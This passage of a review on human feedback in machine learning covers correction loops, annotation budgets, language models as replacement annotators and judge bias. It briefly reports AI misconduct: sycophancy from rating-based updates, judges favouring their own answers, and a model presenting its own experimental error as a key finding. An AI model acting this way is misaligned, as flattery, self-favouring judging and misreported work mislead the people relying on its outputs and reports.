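Developers can use the human answer to each deferred case as a new label. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes an image-recognition system whose developers group errors by type after each round of training and choose representative ones for review. Reviewers decide whether the model or the existing label was wrong before anyone changes the data. Corrected examples can enter later training, but the developers keep a fixed monitoring set out of both training and the choice of confidence thresholds. They also keep near-duplicate images together so that no copy of a test image ends up in the training data.

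Corrections are a biased sample because they come from cases that the model deferred or that users noticed. Suppose a model defers 1,000 of 10,000 cases to people and would have been wrong on 300 of them. It also gets 180 of the 9,000 it answers itself wrong. Its error rate is 30% on the cases people reviewed but 4.8% overall. Training on corrections from the reviewed cases adds many ambiguous cases and none of the confident errors.

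Random audits can correct this. If reviewers check 5% of the released answers, they will find about nine errors. Each audited case represents 20 released ones, so the developer gives it 20 times the weight of a deferred case and estimates 180 errors. The developer can also use these weights in training.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes another approach, which fills in missing labels where experts' decisions are consistent. This barely changed performance on labelled cases but could greatly change it on unlabelled ones. The method would copy any misconception the experts share.

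Approval without checking also turns the model's mistakes into human labels. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) warns that measuring a model's performance against human decisions can be misleading, because those decisions may be wrong. It recommends verifying the decisions first, for example by having outside experts confirm diagnoses or by following up patients.

This problem can occur even while accuracy rises. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) retrained an image classifier for 90 rounds on data that included its own labels. Its tendency to answer "dog" grew, and did so faster when 80% of the new labels came from the model than when 50% did. Accuracy still rose by 1.6 and 2.4 points, because the training set had become ten times larger. A developer should therefore also compare how often the model gives each answer with how often it is the correct answer in an independently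 labelled sample.

Repeatedly updating a model on users' ratings, which helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in 2025, can strengthen a trait. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly training a language model on model-written data usually did not amplify its traits. Preference training could amplify them, but the effect disappeared when the researchers restarted from the initial model in each cycle.

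### What giving feedback does to users

Asking users for corrections may also change their opinion of the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan report three experiments on this in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed the output of a simulated face detector. Some only marked each output as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. The detector was right 80% of the time in all three rounds, regardless of people's feedback.

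The paper's abstract reports that giving corrections lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but in the results, trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and the difference in estimated accuracy fell just short of significance. The clear effect was that people who corrected boxes thought the detector had become worse. Telling people that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

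Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could change the list of words the program had highlighted to explain its choice of subject. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

In every group, people's estimates of accuracy fell over the three rounds with faces and rose with text, although the actual accuracy never changed. A developer therefore cannot rely on users' impressions to tell whether an update has worked. The researchers think that correcting obvious mistakes makes people remember them, while choosing relevant words feels more like teaching the system to think as they do. But only the text program gave reasons for its answers, which could also explain the difference. Feedback was compulsory and never changed either system, so the experiments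 do not show how people react when they choose to give corrections and the corrections work.

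## Dividing a budget between stages and between people and models

People who spend time reviewing deferred cases or naming concepts have less time to label data. The 2020 proposal by Gadiraju and Yang therefore depends on whether an hour of human judgement outside labelling improves a model more than an hour of labelling, which they did not test. To test this, researchers would have to spend equal sums on labels, rationales, concepts and error search, train the same model on each, and test every version on the same unfamiliar inputs. None of the experiments discussed so far did this. Some compared two or three uses of people's time, but rarely at equal cost.

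### Comparisons at equal cost

The randomised study of question writing by Kaushik and colleagues comes closest to an equal-cost comparison, but it matched its training sets by size. Writers earned 15 cents a question, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each success. About 13,600 of the 50,000 questions written to fool BERT succeeded. That group's total pay comes to about 70 cents per successful question, compared with 15 cents for an ordinary question.

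For the same pay, a developer could therefore buy more than four ordinary questions for each one that fooled BERT. Even without the extra questions, ordinary questions gave better results on most unfamiliar data sets. Random questions from the adversarial writers cost about 19 cents each, so they are a fairer comparison. Ordinary questions still gave RoBERTa higher scores on the biomedical, news and trivia tests. Adversarial writing can be worth its higher price when future inputs resemble the ones people attacked, as Wallace and colleagues found with their ten passages.

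Lippmann and colleagues compared equal numbers of people's examples and relabelled errors, but the costs were not equal. Relabelling was almost free because the researchers already had the right answers. People's examples did best on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, where they reduced BERT's confident errors by 56%, compared with 4% for relabelled errors. They did worst on natural language inference, where they increased confident errors by 5%, while relabelled errors reduced them by 7%.

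The choice between more items and more judges per item is also unsettled. Kohli cites an earlier study that compared 10,000 items with one judge each to 1,000 items with ten judges each, but testing only two allocations is not enough to find the best one.

In their work on rationales, Tao and Shokri estimated prices but did not compare models trained on equal budgets. Koh, Balayn and Sharifi Noorian, each with colleagues, ran experiments on concepts, but none included a model trained on extra labels that cost the same. These experiments therefore don't show whether concepts, the kind of input that Gadiraju and Yang most wanted from crowds, are a better use of money than extra labels.

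### What the same money buys

Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 judgements of photographs, or 0.75 cents each. A soft label used 51 judgements on average, so it cost about 38 cents. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 on just over 150,000 questions, or 33 cents a question. They set their pay at $15 an hour, while the photograph task took 15 minutes on average and so paid $6 an hour. At $15 an hour, a soft label would cost 96 cents, nearly three times as much as a question.

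The difference in working time is larger. The 33 cents include pilots, checks and bonuses, while the 38 cents cover only the judges' pay. Counting base pay alone, a question took about 36 seconds of paid time and a soft label took 230 seconds. The table shows what $300 would buy at these speeds and a wage of $15 an hour, excluding platform fees and checking.

| Use of $300 | Amount |
|---|---|
| One judgement per photograph | 16,000 photographs |
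| 10 judgements per photograph | 1,600 photographs |
| 51 judgements per photograph | about 310 photographs |
| Ordinary questions | 2,000 questions |
| Questions that fool BERT, including bonuses | about 430 questions |

The table shows what a developer gives up by choosing one use over another, but not which use is best, because a point of accuracy on photographs is not worth the same as a point on questions. In Kohli's experiments, ten judges were enough to get most of the improvement in matching people's answers. If that also holds for photographs, a developer who pays for ten judges per photograph instead of 51 can cover about five times as many photographs on the same budget.

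A developer can run a pilot to decide how to divide the budget for a particular task. The developer spends $300 on each of the most promising uses, trains a copy of the same model on each set of results, and compares the copies on inputs from a new source. Each $300 should cover the time spent writing instructions and checking the work. Otherwise a use that needs a lot of supervision will look cheaper than it is.

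### One loop through the cycle

The stages can also feed each other. Suppose a model that monitors traffic cameras keeps missing overturned lorries. One loop through the cycle would go as follows:

| Step | Work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in use | Collect deferred cases, complaints and errors from random audits | The product manager chooses which failures are costly enough to pursue |
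| Description | People describe what the failures share, such as "a vehicle on its side" | An expert on road traffic checks the description against successes as well as failures |
| Targeted data | Workers find new photographs that fit the description, and others check the labels | The data manager sets the number and buys ordinary photographs for the same money |
| Retraining | Train one model on the targeted photographs and another on the ordinary ones | The engineer chooses between them by a rule fixed in advance |
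| Fresh failures | New people search for overturned vehicles that the model still misses | A tester who did not work on the repair decides whether it passes |

Each round should save more than it costs. If a model handles N cases a year, an error costs C, and a round lowers the error rate from e₀ to e₁, the yearly saving is:

N × (e₀ − e₁) × C

Suppose there are 100,000 cases a year, an error costs $5 and a round costs $2,000. A round that lowers the error rate from 3% to 2% saves $5,000 a year. If the next round is likely to lower it only to 1.7%, it would save $1,500, which is less than the round costs, so the loop should stop. The error rates have to come from random audits large enough to detect these changes, because failures that people searched for don't show how common errors are. If the ordinary photographs help as much as the targeted ones, the developer can drop the description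 step and just collect more data.

Lippmann and colleagues went through most of this loop once. In a preliminary experiment, they deliberately created gaps in a model's knowledge and showed that the method could repair them. In the main experiment, the real gaps were unknown, so the fall in errors is only indirect evidence that the method closed them. The written causes also give developers a readable record of what went wrong, which relabelling alone does not.

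### Models as labellers

Language models can now do some of this work for much less money. Lippmann and colleagues paid 23 times as much for human contributions as for those from GPT-3.5, and AI has become cheaper since. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Whether the cheaper judgements are good enough depends mostly on the task.

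In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models with human judges on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. They measured agreement among three people with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaced one person's answer on each item with the model's and measured agreement again. The table shows some results for Gemini-3.1 Pro.

| Task | Agreement among people | Agreement after replacing one person |
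|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relation between two sentences (ChaosNLI) | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Preferences between answers (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The last row shows that high agreement among people does not make a task easy for a model. Results also varied between models on the same task. On the photographs, GPT-5.6 Terra lowered agreement from 0.88 to 0.74.

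When the models reasoned step by step, they were acceptable substitutes in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. The count rose to 95 with each model's best prompting method, but that figure is somewhat inflated because a model with up to five chances is more likely to pass by luck. Every model passed on one data set, CEBaB, and none passed on persuasiveness or loneliness.

CIFAR-10H lets researchers check both whether a model agrees with people and whether it is right, because the photographs have separate original labels. An individual person matched those labels 94% of the time. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompting method, nine were at least that accurate. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did. For these photographs, a developer could now buy single labels from a suitable model instead of a crowd.

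A model that always gives the most popular answer raises agreement, but it also removes the disagreement that soft labels are meant to record. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version of the test, which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much.

### When replacement is justified

High accuracy against a majority vote does not show that a model can replace a person, since individual people also differ from the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each person instead:

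1. Have at least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, compare how well the model and that person match the remaining people.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person (ρ_model), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
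4. Test whether ρ_model > ρ_person − ε, where ε is the loss in quality the developer accepts in return for cheaper labels.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct for the number of tests.
6. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the people.

Suppose there are 100 items. The model matches the other people better than Ana does on 18 of them, Ana does better on 12, and they tie on 70. Then ρ_model is 0.88 and ρ_person is 0.82. With ε = 0.1, the test statistic is:

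t = (0.82 − 0.88 − 0.1) / 0.055 = −2.9

This is strong evidence that the model is an acceptable replacement for Ana. With ε = 0, t would be only −1.1, and the same data would not justify replacing her. The developer should therefore choose ε before seeing the results.

With models from before 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, Calderon and colleagues found that at least one model passed on nine of ten data sets. But their test is unsuitable when each person labels only a few items, as often happens with crowd work. Omar and colleagues designed theirs for this situation. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement stays high enough:

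α(mixed) > α(people) − 0.1 × (1 − α(people))

If people's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha has to be reliably above 0.56. In simulations with 100 items, 88% of the models that were more accurate than people passed the test, compared with fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

Either test can mislead. When people barely agree, a model has little to match, and Omar and colleagues found that random answers could pass if alpha was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass by matching only the larger of two groups, so a developer who cares about both should test each separately. If people and the model share a bias, comparing them will not reveal it. And if the supposedly human labels come from workers who used a chatbot, the model will seem closer to people than it is.

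Omar and colleagues replaced one of three judges, so passing the test does not justify replacing all three with the same model. That would remove the independent errors that make a panel useful, because a model that misreads one kind of item will probably misread it every time.

### Judging preferences and their own work

Many developers already use models to choose the better of two answers. Omar and colleagues found that agreement between people (alpha) was below 0.2 on most of their data sets of preferences between generated outputs. A model that passes on those data sets is about as good as another person from the same group, but perhaps neither gives a useful signal.

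A judge may also favour its own answers. A good model's own answers may deserve a high rank, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each judge gave its own medical answers with the rank outside judges gave them. All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, and seven still did so when the researchers removed the scoring rubric. Telling judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would not have helped. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own.

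Not every model has this bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral. All the judges of images and text in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so relatively little.

Some of a model judge's apparent bias toward its own answers is ordinary error, because a weak judge that can't tell which of two solutions is right will sometimes choose its own by mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used models of similar ability to estimate how often this would happen without bias. Correcting for these mistakes removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average on a set of mathematics problems, but seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers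 on multiple-choice questions. A developer can't assume that a judge is biased or that it is fair, and should have people compare a sample of the judge's answers with those of other models.

A model may also miss serious faults in its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on answer length in an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. The model reported this as a key finding about the systems it was testing. A person who checked only the report's clarity could have missed the mistake.

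Models can still take over tasks with clear standards. In the same project, Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it.

### Finding errors and naming concepts

The evidence on using models to red-team and to name concepts is less direct. In Lippmann and colleagues' experiment, simple programs altered texts to produce the errors, and people or GPT-3.5 only had to explain them. GPT-3.5 gave more consistent results across tasks, but people occasionally noticed something it missed. For example, a crowd worker recognised that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible reference. On the sentence-comparison task, people's examples reduced BERT's confident errors by 35% on average, compared with 8% for GPT-3.5's.

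These results suggest dividing the work so that people supply the unusual ideas and a model writes the examples. Lippmann and colleagues did not test this combination, since people wrote examples only for human ideas and GPT-3.5 wrote them only for its own. Their results also come from small classifiers and a teacher model that is now several generations old.

A fair test of automated red-teaming would give people and a model the same budget to attack one chatbot. Outside judges who did not know the source of each attack would then count the distinct, serious failures. Counting all successful attacks would favour a model that finds the same weakness repeatedly.

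To label concepts, a model could name the shaded parts of many photographs, and people could check a random sample of the names. A fluent name can be wrong, so people should test each sampled name by using it to predict which new photographs will activate the part of the network it describes. Developers would still have to test whether the concept affects the output, as they would with names from a crowd.

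### Checking many model labels with a few human ones

Once a model has labelled a large collection, a small human sample can correct conclusions drawn from it. Calderon and colleagues mention several statistical methods for this. The simplest adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample to the model's overall average:

corrected average = average of all model labels + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

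Suppose a model checks 100,000 chatbot replies and marks 12% as unsafe. People judge a random 500 of them without seeing the model's labels. They mark 20 replies as unsafe that the model had passed, and pass 5 that it had marked as unsafe. The net difference is 15 replies, or 3% of the sample, which raises the estimated share of unsafe replies from 12% to 15%.

The margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With the 500 human labels alone, it would be about 3 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 1,300 human labels, so the model's labels save about 800 human judgements. If people and the model disagreed on 15% of the replies instead of 5%, the corrected estimate would be slightly less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

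The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels, so about 5% of the 100,000 replies would still have labels that people would dispute. A filter trained on these labels could learn the model's mistakes. The sample also helps with this problem if the developer looks for patterns in the 25 disagreements. If most of the missed replies concern self-harm, for example, people should label more replies on that subject.

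The human sample also has to be recent and come from the inputs that matter. A model that matches people on familiar replies may fail on a new language or a new kind of request, so each new source needs its own sample, as does each update to the model. At $15 an hour and the speed in Peterson and colleagues' experiment, three judgements on each of 100 photographs would cost about $6. If each judgement took two minutes, a sample of the same size would take ten hours and cost $150.
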